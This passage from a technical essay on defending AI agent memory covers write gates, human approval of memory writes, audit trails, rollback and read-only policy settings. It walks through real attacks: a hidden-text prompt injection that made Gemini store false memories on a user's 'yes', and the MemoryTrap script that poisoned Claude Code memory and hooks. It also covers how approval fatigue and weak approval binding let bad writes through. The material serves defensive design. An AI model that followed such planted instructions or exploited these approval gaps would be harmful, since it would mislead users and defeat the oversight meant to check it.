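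The weak performance of source weighting is only weak evidence against source rules of this kind. Weighting makes an untrusted entry less likely to appear in a search, but the agent can still use the entry if it is retrieved. A source rule at the gate keeps certain entries out of usable memory altogether.

In the base-rate example, suppose all ten hostile inputs are emails or web pages meant to plant payees, procedures or permissions. A gate with correct labels and types would hold or reject the resulting entries whether or not the scanner flagged them, so the three misses would no longer reach usable memory. Many of the false alarms would also be less disruptive, because the software could attach the warning to the entry without immediately asking the user about it.

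The source rules leave two problems. A false claim mentioned in passing on a web page can still enter the separate store for outside claims and mislead the user when the assistant repeats it. Text that the employee pastes into the chat may also carry the wrong label. A scanner can catch some of these cases, especially when the text contains an obvious command.

The source rules also hold harmless entries, such as a real supplier's new address in a real email. MPBench doesn't measure how often this would happen, and the rate will vary with the assistant's work. A clean scan shouldn't be enough to release these entries from quarantine, because even PromptArmor would miss 57.5% of the attacks without overt instructions.

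## Letting people review and undo memory writes

Someone has to decide what happens to the entries a gate holds, and to repair the memory when the gate accepts a false one. In products, "review" refers to several arrangements that catch different mistakes at different times.

| Form of review | When it happens | What it can catch | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after a write | Seconds after the agent stores the entry | An entry the user can see is wrong while she still remembers the conversation | Noticing a short message and opening it |
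| Approval before a write | Before the agent can use the entry | A bad entry before it does any harm | A decision about each write, often in the middle of other work |
| Periodic inspection | Days or weeks later | Old, odd or unwanted entries still in the store | Reading the whole list and recalling what she said |
| Audit trail with rollback | Usually after something has gone wrong | Changes and deletions that everyone missed | An investigation by someone who can read the records |

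ChatGPT's "Memory updated" message is a notice, which takes the user almost no effort to read but appears when the entry is already in use. Periodic inspection catches a false entry only if it looks wrong by itself, and a false account number for the Lisbon office looks just like a real one in a list of saved facts. Deletions are also hard to spot by inspection because the user has to remember what used to be there, but an audit trail records them.

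Some products now ask users to approve memories instead of leaving them to inspect what was saved. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes a coding agent that used to save memories automatically, so users had to open the raw memory file to check them. Now each proposed memory waits as a draft. A line under the agent's reply shows how many are pending, and the user can approve, edit or discard each one without leaving the chat. Chase (2026), in *How we built Agent Builder's memory system*, describes a stricter default at LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Its Agent Builder asks for approval before every change to memory, mainly because of prompt injection, although users can turn the requests off. Neither company reports how many bad entries its reviewers stop.

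### A request that a person can judge

Suppose the office assistant's memory includes an account for the Lisbon office, ending in 4471, which came from the company directory. An email then claims that the office has changed banks. The gate quarantines the new number, and the software asks whether to promote it to usable memory. A bad request would be:

> Update the Lisbon office's details so that future payments go smoothly? Yes / No

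The employee can't see the new number, where it came from or that it would replace an existing one. The wording also presents the change as helpful before she has had a chance to judge it. A better request would show her this:

| Part of the request | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Exact text to be stored | "The Lisbon office takes deposits at the account ending 9038." |
| Source | An email received on 1 September, with a link to the original. The sender's name is "Lisbon Accounts", which the software has not verified. |
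| Entry it replaces | "The Lisbon office takes deposits at the account ending 4471", from the company directory |
| Scope | All future trips booked for this employee |
| What it would change | The €600 deposit due on 15 September would go to the new account. |
| Possible answers | Approve, reject, or keep holding |

The request shows her what to check, but she still has to find out whether the account has changed, which she can do by calling the Lisbon office on a number she already has. It includes a third answer because she may not be able to check straight away, and she would be more likely to guess if she had only two buttons. If the finance department is responsible for payment details, the request should go there instead, since she has no authority over that data.

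As with source labels, the software should fill in these fields instead of the model, because a model's explanations can persuade a human reviewer to allow something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver for Claude Code's commands that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it in the same way.

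### When an ordinary reply counts as permission

Johann Rehberger's attack on Gemini shows how an assistant can act on consent that the user never gave. He explains the attack in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, and the OECD recorded it in February 2025 in *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*.

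Google's safeguard for sensitive tools appeared to cover the memory tool, so Rehberger took an indirect route. He uploaded a document and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini include a condition in its summary that a simple reply from the user, even "no", would trigger a memory write. The summary ended by offering to say more about the document's subject. When Rehberger answered "yes", Gemini treated the answer as a direct instruction and stored several false facts about him.

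Rehberger calls this kind of failure a confused deputy in *Google Gemini*, an earlier Embrace The Red post about the same assistant. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Gemini was allowed to write to memory for its user, and the document's author exploited that permission through the user's reply.

Gemini showed a notice when it used the memory tool, with a link to the saved entries. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the risk as low. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that they could still significantly affect an individual. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work on ordinary users. The MPBench results for commands that wait for a reply suggest that the weakness isn't limited to Gemini.

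tianpan.co's *Agent Memory Poisoning* cites this technique as a way around confirmation dialogs. That conclusion is too broad, because Gemini never displayed a dialog about the memory. The user answered a question about the document, in a conversation whose wording an outsider had influenced. Rehberger himself recommends explicit confirmation before an assistant saves a memory.

### Tying an approval to one write

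Two requirements follow from the Gemini case. Approval has to come through an interface the model can't write to, because a user's reply in the chat may answer a question that an outsider composed. The approval also has to identify the write it covers, or the software could use a genuine click on one request to authorise another.

Anthropic's automated approver provides some evidence that a general reading of the conversation isn't enough, even without an attacker. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

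The software can make the connection exact with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if the data does. It computes one from everything the employee saw:

fingerprint = H(text, source, scope, replaced entry)

When she clicks "Approve", the software stores the fingerprint with her verified identity. Before writing, it recomputes the fingerprint and proceeds only if the two match, she has authority over that scope, and no earlier write has used the approval. If the assistant changes 9038 to another number while the request is waiting, the fingerprints differ and the software has to ask again. It also has to ask again if another session has already changed the entry she agreed to replace.

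LangChain's approval hooks cover part of this. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the software checks each tool call against a policy, pauses the agent if the call needs review, and saves its state so that a reviewer can answer later. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it with an explanation, or respond in place of the tool. The default request shows the tool's name and arguments, which can include the exact text of a memory. It has no standard field for the memory's source or likely effect, so developers have to add these in a custom description.

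By default, LangChain groups all the calls from one turn and matches the reviewer's answers to them by order. If an application displays a seat preference and a new payee in the wrong order, the employee's approval of the seat could authorise the payee. In the newer per-call mode, each request has an identifier that the answer must refer to. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release.

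Developers can also attach a condition so that only certain calls pause. LangChain checks the condition again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs review, the tool runs even if the person rejected it. Suppose a write needs review only if it would replace an existing entry. The employee rejects the new payee, but another session has deleted the old entry in the meantime. The condition is now false, so the assistant stores the payee anyway. A safer condition depends only on the call itself, such as the path of the file it would write to.

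If a reviewer uses "respond" to refuse a memory write, the agent may act as if the entry was saved, because the model receives the message as a successful result. A version of LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* for its Deep Agents package also shows a configuration in which "approve" is the only answer allowed. This can ensure that somebody sees a write, but gives them no way to reject it.

### Approval fatigue

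A person who answers many requests tends to stop reading them. Anthropic's engineers first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These figures concern commands rather than memory writes.

Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

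The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had no project of their own to protect, so they might have been more careful at work. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these prompts with its automated approver, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is far too low for a reliable check.

The usual way to reduce review requests is to ask people only about writes that could do serious harm. If the office assistant proposes 40 entries a week and three of them are contacts, payees or procedures, reviewing only those three reduces the number of requests from about 2,080 a year to 156. The other entries can go through the gate's fixed rules, with a notice and a history in case one turns out to be wrong.

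This is sensible, but the study suggests it isn't enough. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the number of requests explains only part of the problem, and their content probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read a plan more closely because it describes what will happen to their work. They may also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a false memory.

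A programmer can tell from a command's text that it deletes a database, but can't tell from a payee's account number that it belongs to a thief. The automated approver's 89% may therefore not apply to memory either. Sending fewer, more detailed requests is still better than asking about everything, as long as the most dangerous writes don't depend on a person's attention. This is why the gate described earlier rejects permissions outright.

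Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a memory system requests approval too often, the users who write to memory most could turn the approval step off.

### Anthropic's memory versions

An audit trail lets people review a memory write even if nobody was paying attention when it happened. Anthropic provides one in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. A memory store in this service is a collection of text documents that the agent sees as files in a directory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a document creates a memory version, which nobody can alter afterwards except to erase sensitive content.

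According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, when it happened and who made it. If the change created or modified the memory, the version also keeps the full text and a hash. The recorded author can be an API key, an automated service account, an agent session or a person using Anthropic's console. For an agent session, the version identifies only the session, not the user or key that started it, so an investigator has to look that up separately.

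According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can use this log to tell which agent and session a memory came from. If the assistant read a company calendar, two emails and a hotel website in one session, the version, unlike a source label, doesn't show which of them supplied the account number. The session's event record narrows this down because it lists the agent's tool calls and their results in order, so an investigator can see what the assistant had read before it wrote the entry.

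How long a version lasts depends on what has happened to the memory since:

| Situation | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| The version is less than 30 days old | The version, even if someone has deleted the memory |
| The version is older and the memory still exists | The recent versions, whatever their age |
| The version is older and the memory has been deleted | No guarantee |
| Someone has permanently deleted the whole store | Nothing |

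The exception for existing memories helps against poisoning, which may go unnoticed for weeks. If the last good version of a note dates from June, it should still be available in October as long as the note has changed little since. The guide doesn't specify how many versions count as recent, so a note that the agent rewrites every day could lose its last good version after a month. Developers who want a longer history have to export it themselves.

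The API has no restore operation. To roll back a memory, a developer lists its versions, retrieves the right one and writes its content back as an ordinary update. If the memory has been deleted, the developer creates it again from a version that still exists. The rollback is saved as a new version, so the false text stays in the history for anyone investigating it. The developer can include a hash of the current text with the update, and the service will reject the update if another session has changed the memory since.

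LangChain's memory has weaker protection against such collisions. LangChain's *Memory* says that when two conversations write to the same file at once, the later write can replace the earlier one. It suggests that the model will usually recover from a failed write, but an approved correction could still be lost if a session with an old copy saved its version a moment later. For auditing, LangChain points developers to its tracing service, where each file write appears as a tool call. A trace shows what the agent wrote, but the documentation doesn't describe how to restore an earlier state.

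### Consolidation into a separate store

Agents also rewrite their memory in bulk to merge duplicates and remove old entries. A single pass may change hundreds of notes, too many to approve individually while the agent waits. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job, in research preview, called a "dream". It reads a memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a separate, reorganised store without modifying the original. A developer can inspect the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it. If the job fails or someone cancels it, the partial result stays in the new store.

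This makes a bad consolidation easy to reject if someone reviews it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming can also update memory automatically. Automatic updates give up that advantage. Reviewing a store is also a lot of work, since it can hold up to 10,000 memories. A reviewer would do better with a list of differences that starts with new or changed contacts, payees and procedures.

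One of the job's stated aims is to replace contradicted entries with the latest value, which will be false if a false claim arrives after the true one. In Singh's simulation, a memory that followed this rule failed after a single false observation. For the Lisbon office, a dream could "correct" 4471 to 9038 in every note that mentions it. The reviewer should therefore see each replaced value next to the new one, with its source.

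In LangChain's suggested design, a second agent reads recent conversations and merges what it learns into the main agent's memory store. The documentation's example runs this agent every six hours. If it merges something false, the error can affect the next conversation before anyone has seen it. Developers could add an approval hook to the second agent, but because it runs on a schedule, there may be nobody available to approve its changes.

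### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an entry changes what the agent reads next time. It doesn't recall an email or return a payment, and it doesn't correct other notes that the agent based on the false entry. The post on tianpan.co argues that a team needs to be able to find and remove every entry derived from a bad source, but doesn't explain how.

The following recovery is an illustration. Suppose the office assistant had no write gate, and stored the new account number from the email on 1 September. On 6 October, the Lisbon office calls to ask why its deposit never arrived. By then, the false entry has spread:

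| Date | Item | Based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Note A: the Lisbon office's account ends in 9038 | The email | Restore 4471 after checking the directory |
| 8 September | Note B: a booking procedure that includes a deposit to 9038 | Note A and the employee's instructions | Correct the account and keep the other steps |
| 15 September | A payment of €600 to 9038 | Note B | Contact the bank |
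| 16 September | Note C: the Lisbon booking procedure works without problems | The payment | Delete |
| 22 September | Note D: a trip summary with the aisle seat preference and the account | Note A and the employee's preference | Write it again from correct notes |

The employer's technical staff first suspend the assistant's payments and memory writes so that the problem can't grow while they work. They search the memory for 9038 and find notes A, B and D. The version history shows which session changed note A, and the record of that session leads them to the email.

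The search misses note C because it doesn't contain the number. To find it, they have to follow the links between items. They start with a set *S*₀ that contains only note A, and repeatedly add anything based on an item already in the set:

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ {every item with at least one source in *S*ₙ}

The first round adds notes B and D, the second adds the payment, and the third adds note C. The fourth adds nothing, so they stop. They find note C only because the record includes actions as well as memory entries. Otherwise, the assistant would have kept a note endorsing a procedure that sent money to a thief.

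An ancestry graph like MemLineage's would supply these links directly. With Anthropic's records, the staff could approximate MemLineage's simplest method by treating everything a session read before a write as a possible source. Someone would then have to review and clear the unrelated notes this method includes, but any derived note the search missed would stay in use.

They then repair each item separately. The good version of note A is well over 30 days old, but the service has kept it because the assistant edited the note instead of deleting it and creating another. Note D needs to be rewritten rather than deleted because the seat preference in it is genuine. Restoring the entire memory to 31 August would be quicker, but it would erase everything valid the assistant had learned since then and would not recover the €600.

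The staff also have to look for other entries from the same email, and for payments or messages from every session that used one of the affected notes. The email is still in the mailbox, so the next scheduled check could store its claim again, and the old transcripts still contain the false number. The staff therefore have to quarantine the email and leave the affected sessions out of the next consolidation, which Anthropic's service allows because the developer chooses which transcripts a dream reads.

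## Keeping rules and permissions out of writable and searchable memory

If a poisoned note raises the office assistant's spending limit, every later booking looks acceptable and nobody is asked to review it. Designers can prevent this by keeping rules where the assistant's memory tools can't change them, and applying them whether or not a memory search finds them.

A policy entry states what the agent may, must or must not do, or who is authorised. A protected key is a named policy setting, such as the spending limit, that only an authenticated administrator or owner can change. The agent's memory tools cannot change it.

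### Telling policy from preferences and facts

A memory entry can record a fact about the world, a preference among actions the agent is already allowed to take, or a policy on which actions are allowed. All three can be one-line sentences, so a designer needs a test that doesn't depend on wording. An entry is policy if a false version of it would let the agent do something it would otherwise refuse or ask about, or if it has to hold even when a later message seems to withdraw it.

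| Entry | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user prefers aisle seats | Preference | She may book either seat |
| The hotel serves breakfast until 10:00 | Fact | An error costs her a meal |
| Never book the user on an overnight flight | Preference | She can change her mind in her next message |
| Never log in without the second check | Policy | It has to hold even if a message seems to waive it |
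| A trip may cost at most €1,500 | Policy | A higher figure would allow bookings the employer has ruled out |
| The travel manager can approve exceptions | Policy | It says who is authorised, though it reads like a fact about a colleague |

AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, similarly separates source material, memory and instructions. A web page is a source, and a note that an agent takes from it may become memory. Neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it was stored. The overview applies the same rule to the agent's own conclusions, so a pattern the agent noticed while working has a different status from a convention that the project's maintainers have approved.

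### When the agent can rewrite the rule

If a rule is kept in a writable store, anything that can cause a write could change it. For example, if the spending limit were an ordinary memory entry, any of the four write channels that Dash and colleagues describe could change it. A write gate that rejects permissions helps only if the write goes through it and the software recognises the entry as a permission.

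In the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, a script in the project's packages wrote to memory without using a memory tool. According to Cisco, the script ran with the rights of the developer's account and overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed a global settings file that controls hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. One hook then added the attacker's text to every prompt. The script also turned automatic memory back on each time the developer started Claude Code, in case she had disabled it.

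The version Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. Claude recommended a source file in the project's shared history, advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

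Anthropic has since removed user memories from the system prompt, which gives a poisoned note less authority, but the notes still reach the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of its main memory file, whichever comes first, into every session and treats the contents as context.

The files also remain writable by scripts like the one in the attack. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted, says scripts running under it may intentionally change settings and memories, and holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. This boundary is reasonable for a developer's own preferences, because a hostile program with the developer's permissions could do more harm than editing a note. It doesn't suit an employer's limits, which have to hold even if an employee,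 or a script the employee has run, tries to change them.

### When the agent has to search for the rule

A rule that can't be altered still has no effect if the search doesn't return it. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example of this kind of failure, in which a made-up person called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The test question is whether she would send one from a distant resort. The store contains the hometown condition, but the search instead returns a vaguer note that she writes during "certain visits to places", and the model answers "maybe".

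Memory searches are especially likely to miss rules because a request often doesn't resemble the rule that governs it. *Decision Context* (2026) found that formatting rules, such as one to include "USD", have no embedding similarity to the queries they apply to, so a vector search has no basis for returning them. The paper also points out that a rule that depends on data from a tool can't be evaluated when the user makes the request. For example, "Book me a flight to Lisbon" doesn't mention money, and the assistant learns the price only after searching for flights, when the memory search may already be over.

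Even a good search fails too often for a rule that must always apply. Suppose each search has a 95% chance of returning the spending limit when it is relevant, independently of the others. Over 20 bookings, the chance that the limit appears every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the assistant would probably make at least one booking without seeing it.

A search that misses a prohibition is more dangerous than one that misses a confirmation, because the agent then has no reason to stop. When the search in Xu and colleagues' experiment missed a confirmation, their firewall blocked a legitimate action, which was inconvenient but safe. An attacker can cause a search to miss a prohibition without changing the rule itself. Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, warns that someone who floods a store with entries can push genuine results out of the prompt.

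The clearest measurements of what happens when a rule leaves the context come from compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave models a policy and found no violations while the policy was in full context. After a single compaction, the pooled violation rate was 30%, and it reached 59% for the two most affected models. A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the policy, including summaries made under two kinds of attack. Models never violated the policy in the 90 cases where it survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 cases where it had disappeared.

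The study also checked that the summary's length or quality didn't cause the violations. With the GLM model, a summary that omitted the policy led to violations in 60% of cases. Restoring the policy to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%, so removing the rule was enough to cause the violations. The uncompressed context in this comparison was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result doesn't show that a model will still obey a visible rule after hours of work.

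*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested longer tasks and found that, on average, agents were missing about one of three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents kept information they could read again from disk but lost some rules that existed only in the conversation. These experiments tested summaries rather than memory searches, but in both cases the software should reload the rules from a fixed place instead of relying on a model or a similarity score to select them.

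Loading every rule at the start has drawbacks. Anthropic recommends keeping each of Claude Code's instruction files under 200 lines because longer ones take up context and reduce compliance. *Decision Context* adds that a rule shown in a case it doesn't fit can make the answer worse than having no memory. Claude Code can instead load narrower rules only when the agent reads a file whose path matches a pattern. A fixed pattern is more predictable than a similarity search, but it can also miss a relevant rule, because the rule doesn't load if the agent acts without first reading a matching file.

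The office assistant needs few enough rules to load them all, but it may still not follow them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an agent retrieved a valid constraint but failed to turn it into the right action. A spending limit therefore also needs a check that doesn't depend on the model.

### Building the protection in layers

A small schema is enough for the office assistant. It separates settings that belong to the employer from entries that the assistant may write.

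```
protected:        # changed only through the employer's console
  travel.trip_limit_eur: 1500
  payments.approval: each_payment
  payments.standing_approvals: []
  login.second_factor: required
  tools.enabled: [calendar, mail, booking, payment]
  access.policy_owner: travel_manager

ordinary:         # the assistant's memory tool may write these
  travel.seat: aisle | window | no_preference
  calendar.time_format: 12h | 24h
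  travel.hotel_notes: text, up to 300 characters
```

The memory tool should accept writes only to the names under `ordinary` and refuse all others, including those under `protected`. Blocking only the protected names is not enough, because the model might accidentally get around the block by saving a protected setting under another name, such as `trip_budget`. Zep gives an example of such a restricted tool, `record_user_preference`, which takes a subject, a field, a value and the event that supports it.

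OWASP's Agent Memory Guard instead records a hash of protected keys that should never change, such as `identity.user_id`, and flags a mismatch if something has altered them without going through the guard. This would help against a script that edits the store directly, as long as the script can't also replace the recorded hash. The check detects a change only after it has happened, so it is useful alongside refusing the write but can't replace it.

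Protected values belong in a configuration service or a read-only store, outside the account the assistant runs under. If the assistant has a command line and write access to the policy file, it can edit the file directly even when the memory tool blocks the change.

At the start of every session and after each compaction, the software copies the protected values into the prompt. This lets the assistant look for flights within the limit instead of proposing one that the payment tool will refuse. Zep's *Memory security best practices* advises developers to keep stable policy in the developer or system message and to send retrieved memory in a separate message. This keeps retrieved notes out of the policy message, although models don't reliably give messages priority according to their role.

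The payment tool then checks the rule in code when the assistant tries to pay:

```
function before_payment(payment, trip):
    policy = read_current_policy()
    if policy is unavailable:
        return DENY
    if spent(trip) + payment.amount > policy.trip_limit_eur:
        return DENY
    if payment matches a current standing approval:
        return ALLOW
    if payment matches an unused approval:
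        return ALLOW
    return ASK
```

The check reads the current policy instead of the copy in the prompt, which may be out of date in a long session. It also adds up everything spent on the trip, because a check on single payments would let the assistant split a €2,400 trip into two €1,200 bookings. An agent that learns from its successes might then save the split as a useful procedure.

The function's inputs are the payment, the trip's spending record, the policy and the recorded approvals. It doesn't read memory, so no change to memory can alter its decision about a particular payment. Memory can still influence which payment the assistant attempts, so catching a false account number would also require a check of the recipient's source, like the one in Louck's design.

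Claude Code's PreToolUse hook is a suitable place for this kind of check. According to Anthropic, it runs after the model has filled in a tool's parameters and before the software processes the call, when the amount and the recipient are available. In its guidance on agent security for businesses, OpenAI sets a useful standard for such checks by saying that authorisation and policy controls must stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

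A warning in the prompt doesn't meet that standard. AAIF reports tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which the software added a warning that stored context had come from another agent. The warning cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The reduction is large, but failing a third of the time is still far too often for a control such as a payment limit.

Some rules can't be written as code. Software can compare a price with a limit, but it can't easily tell whether a reply was respectful or whether a train was a reasonable alternative to a flight. The best protection available for such rules is to load them reliably into the model's context, and designers should expect the model to break them occasionally.

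### Letting authorised people change the rules

Employers raise limits and replace travel providers, so the policy needs to be changeable. The travel manager changes the limit by signing in to the employer's console. The software records who made the change, the old and new values, and an expiry date if the change is temporary. The assistant can draft a request for the manager, but submitting the request doesn't change the setting.

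The assistant must not be able to complete the sign-in itself. If the travel manager uses the same kind of assistant, and it controls a browser where she is already signed in to the console, a hostile email could get it to raise the limit through the official page. The record would then show an authenticated change made by her. To prevent this, the console should show the exact change on a device the assistant doesn't control and require fresh proof of her identity from that device.

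An email announcing a new limit doesn't change the limit, even if the email is genuine. The assistant should tell the employee that the console still shows €1,500 and suggest she ask the travel manager to update it. This delays a legitimate increase by a few minutes or hours, a minor drawback because limits rarely change.

### Instruction files, settings and learned procedures

Protecting the limit achieves little if the agent can rewrite a different file that has the same effect. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) divides OpenClaw's persistent files into three kinds according to what they do:

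| Kind | Files | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | `MEMORY.md` | Learned facts, the owner's preferences and patterns of behaviour |
| Identity | `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md`, `AGENTS.md` | The agent's persona and values, the owner's profile and operating rules |
| Capability | `skills/` | Instructions for tools, and scripts |

Most of the identity files effectively set policy. An edit to `AGENTS.md` could tell the agent to skip a confirmation, and an edit to `USER.md` could change whom it regards as its owner. Skills can be more dangerous because they may contain code that runs directly on the machine without the model interpreting it. Filtering the text the model reads would not affect what that code does.

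Agent settings need the same protection. In the MemoryTrap case, turning automatic memory back on gave the poisoned notes a way to return, even though the setting looked like a matter of convenience. Idan Habler, who co-wrote Cisco's report, argues in OWASP's post that a local configuration file can become part of the model's control plane, which governs how the rest of the system behaves. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, he recommends governing memory as strictly as secrets, identities and essential system configuration.

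Requiring an administrator's approval for everything an agent stores would make learning very difficult. An assistant that had to ask before noting how a booking portal works would not save anyone time. Stored procedures are the hard case because their usefulness comes from changing what the agent does.

One workable approach is to let learned procedures use permissions but not change them. The assistant may learn that the portal shows cheaper fares after the user enters a company code, or that it should check the calendar before it searches for flights. It may not add a tool, raise a limit, widen its access or remove a required check. If code enforces these restrictions whenever the assistant acts, a bad procedure can waste time or lead to a poor choice of flight, but it can't override them.

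LangChain similarly distinguishes skills an agent learned, which it can edit, from skills developers defined, which are typically read-only. A new procedure can stay in quarantine until someone approves it for use, especially if it contains a script. Approved scripts should still make payments through the ordinary payment tool, because a script with its own payment credentials could bypass every check above.

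*Decision Context* found that agents complied better with memories written as directives, which is a good reason to write real policy as short, direct instructions. The finding also suggests that a poisoned directive would be more effective than a poisoned observation, so software that turns an agent's observations into rules should treat the conversion as a change in authority.

### Protected settings in current products

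LangChain, Anthropic and Letta, which makes a platform for agents with long-term memory, all let developers make memory read-only, but memory is writable by default. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* defines a memory block as a section of text that the software places at the start of the agent's prompt.

| Product | Place for rules | How the rules reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Memory store attached as read-only | The agent opens the files |
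| LangChain Deep Agents | Organisation memory with writes denied | The software loads the file into the prompt |
| Letta | Memory block marked read-only | The block is always in the prompt |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` or documentation in the repository | Codex reads the project's files |
| Claude Code | Managed settings | The software loads the instructions and enforces the settings |

In Claude Managed Agents, the filesystem enforces the restriction by blocking any write the model attempts to a store attached as `read_only`. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in its guide that stores attach with `read_write` access by default, so a successful prompt injection could write malicious content that later sessions would treat as trusted. It recommended `read_only` for any store the agent doesn't need to change. The default is the same in the current guide, so the risk remains for developers who don't change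 it.

Access is also set each time a store is attached to a session, so one session can have read-only access while another can write to the same store. Agents cannot change a company's rules only if every session attaches the store holding them as read-only. Anthropic gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation alongside a writable store for each user, which suits the office assistant.

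A read-only store doesn't guarantee that the agent reads the rules. According to Anthropic, the software adds a short description of each store to the system prompt, but the agent has to open the files to read them. A developer can put a few essential rules in the store's `instructions` field, which also goes into the prompt and holds up to 4,096 characters. On a company's own servers, the directory is a synchronised copy of the store instead of a live mount, so developers should test that the agent can't change the copy it reads.

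LangChain suggests that application code, not the agent, should fill an organisation's memory. Developers can deny writes to particular paths, add hooks for their own checks, or require human approval for sensitive paths. The main example on LangChain's page loads a compliance file into the agent's memory but omits the rule that denies writes, so if a developer copied only that example, the agent could edit the compliance policy.

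Letta's blocks meet both requirements more directly. A block is always in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for it, and a block marked `read_only` can't be changed with the agent's memory tools. Letta says only the developer can modify it. The developer does so through the API, so the agent must not have access to the developer's key. Letta's example is a block of company policies, including one to protect customer data. The block ensures that the agent sees that policy, but the developer still has to decide which tools may send customer data and where.

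OpenAI deals with the problem mostly through advice. It tells teams to keep required guidance for Codex in `AGENTS.md` or in documentation checked into the repository, and not to treat memories, which it calls "a helpful local recall layer", as the only source for rules that must always apply. Checked-in files have a version history, and a team can require review before anyone changes them. But coding agents edit repository files as part of their job, so the advice protects the rules only if someone reads the agent's proposed changes to those files.

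Claude Code comes closest to the schema above. An administrator can put organisation-wide instructions under the `claudeMd` key in the managed settings, and the key has no effect in user, project or local settings. Users can't exclude managed instructions. Anthropic also says that instructions only guide the model, while the client enforces settings such as `permissions.deny`, which blocks chosen tools, commands or file paths. The managed instruction file is in a system directory where changing files normally requires administrator rights, so a script like the one in MemoryTrap, running as an ordinary user, shouldn't be able to rewrite it.

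Claude Code reloads the main project instructions from disk after compaction. It reloads instruction files in subdirectories only when it next reads a file there, and rules that the user gave only in conversation can disappear.

### The spending limit

The employer's €1,500 limit is stored under `travel.trip_limit_eur`, which only the travel manager can change. The assistant sees the limit at the start of each session and plans trips accordingly. If the cheapest suitable flight and hotel come to €1,620, the payment tool blocks the payment that would take the total over the limit. The assistant can then explain the shortfall and draft a request for an exception.

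If the travel manager agrees, she sets a higher limit for that trip in the console, with an expiry date, rather than approving it by email for the assistant to remember. If the assistant saved the exception as an ordinary memory, a later summary could easily omit the name of the trip and turn the exception into a general increase in the limit.

The assistant also shouldn't keep its own copy of the limit, because the copy would be out of date once the employer changed the setting. The payment tool would still apply the right figure, but the assistant might tell the employee that a hotel is over her budget when the new limit allows it. When she asks about her budget, the assistant should read the protected setting.

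### "The user always approves payments to this firm"

This entry is harder to classify because it may be true. Suppose the employee has approved 12 payments to a hotel booking firm and refused none. The entry describes her past behaviour, contains no command and comes from trusted records. But its only likely effect is to make the assistant stop asking for her approval, so it works as a permission.

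The history doesn't justify that permission. Twelve approvals out of 12 are statistically compatible with her refusing up to about 22% of such requests in the long run. She may also have approved some of the payments without reading the requests. Most importantly, she approved specific amounts to one account, but the sentence covers any amount to anyone who uses the firm's name.

The assistant can keep the useful part as a dated record: "The user approved 12 payments to this firm between March and September 2026." The software should produce this record from its approval log, so that a web page can't supply the number. The assistant can use the record to find an old invoice or suggest the firm again, but it shouldn't treat the record as approval for the next payment. *MemSyco-Bench* describes a similar mistake, in which an agent recommended a model that the user generally preferred despite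 acknowledging that another had better numbers.

If the employee is tired of the requests and her employer allows it, she can ask for a standing approval in the protected settings. The approval would name the firm's account and set a maximum amount and an expiry date, such as "up to €200 per payment until 31 December". A payment to a new account would need her approval again, even if the invoice had the same logo.

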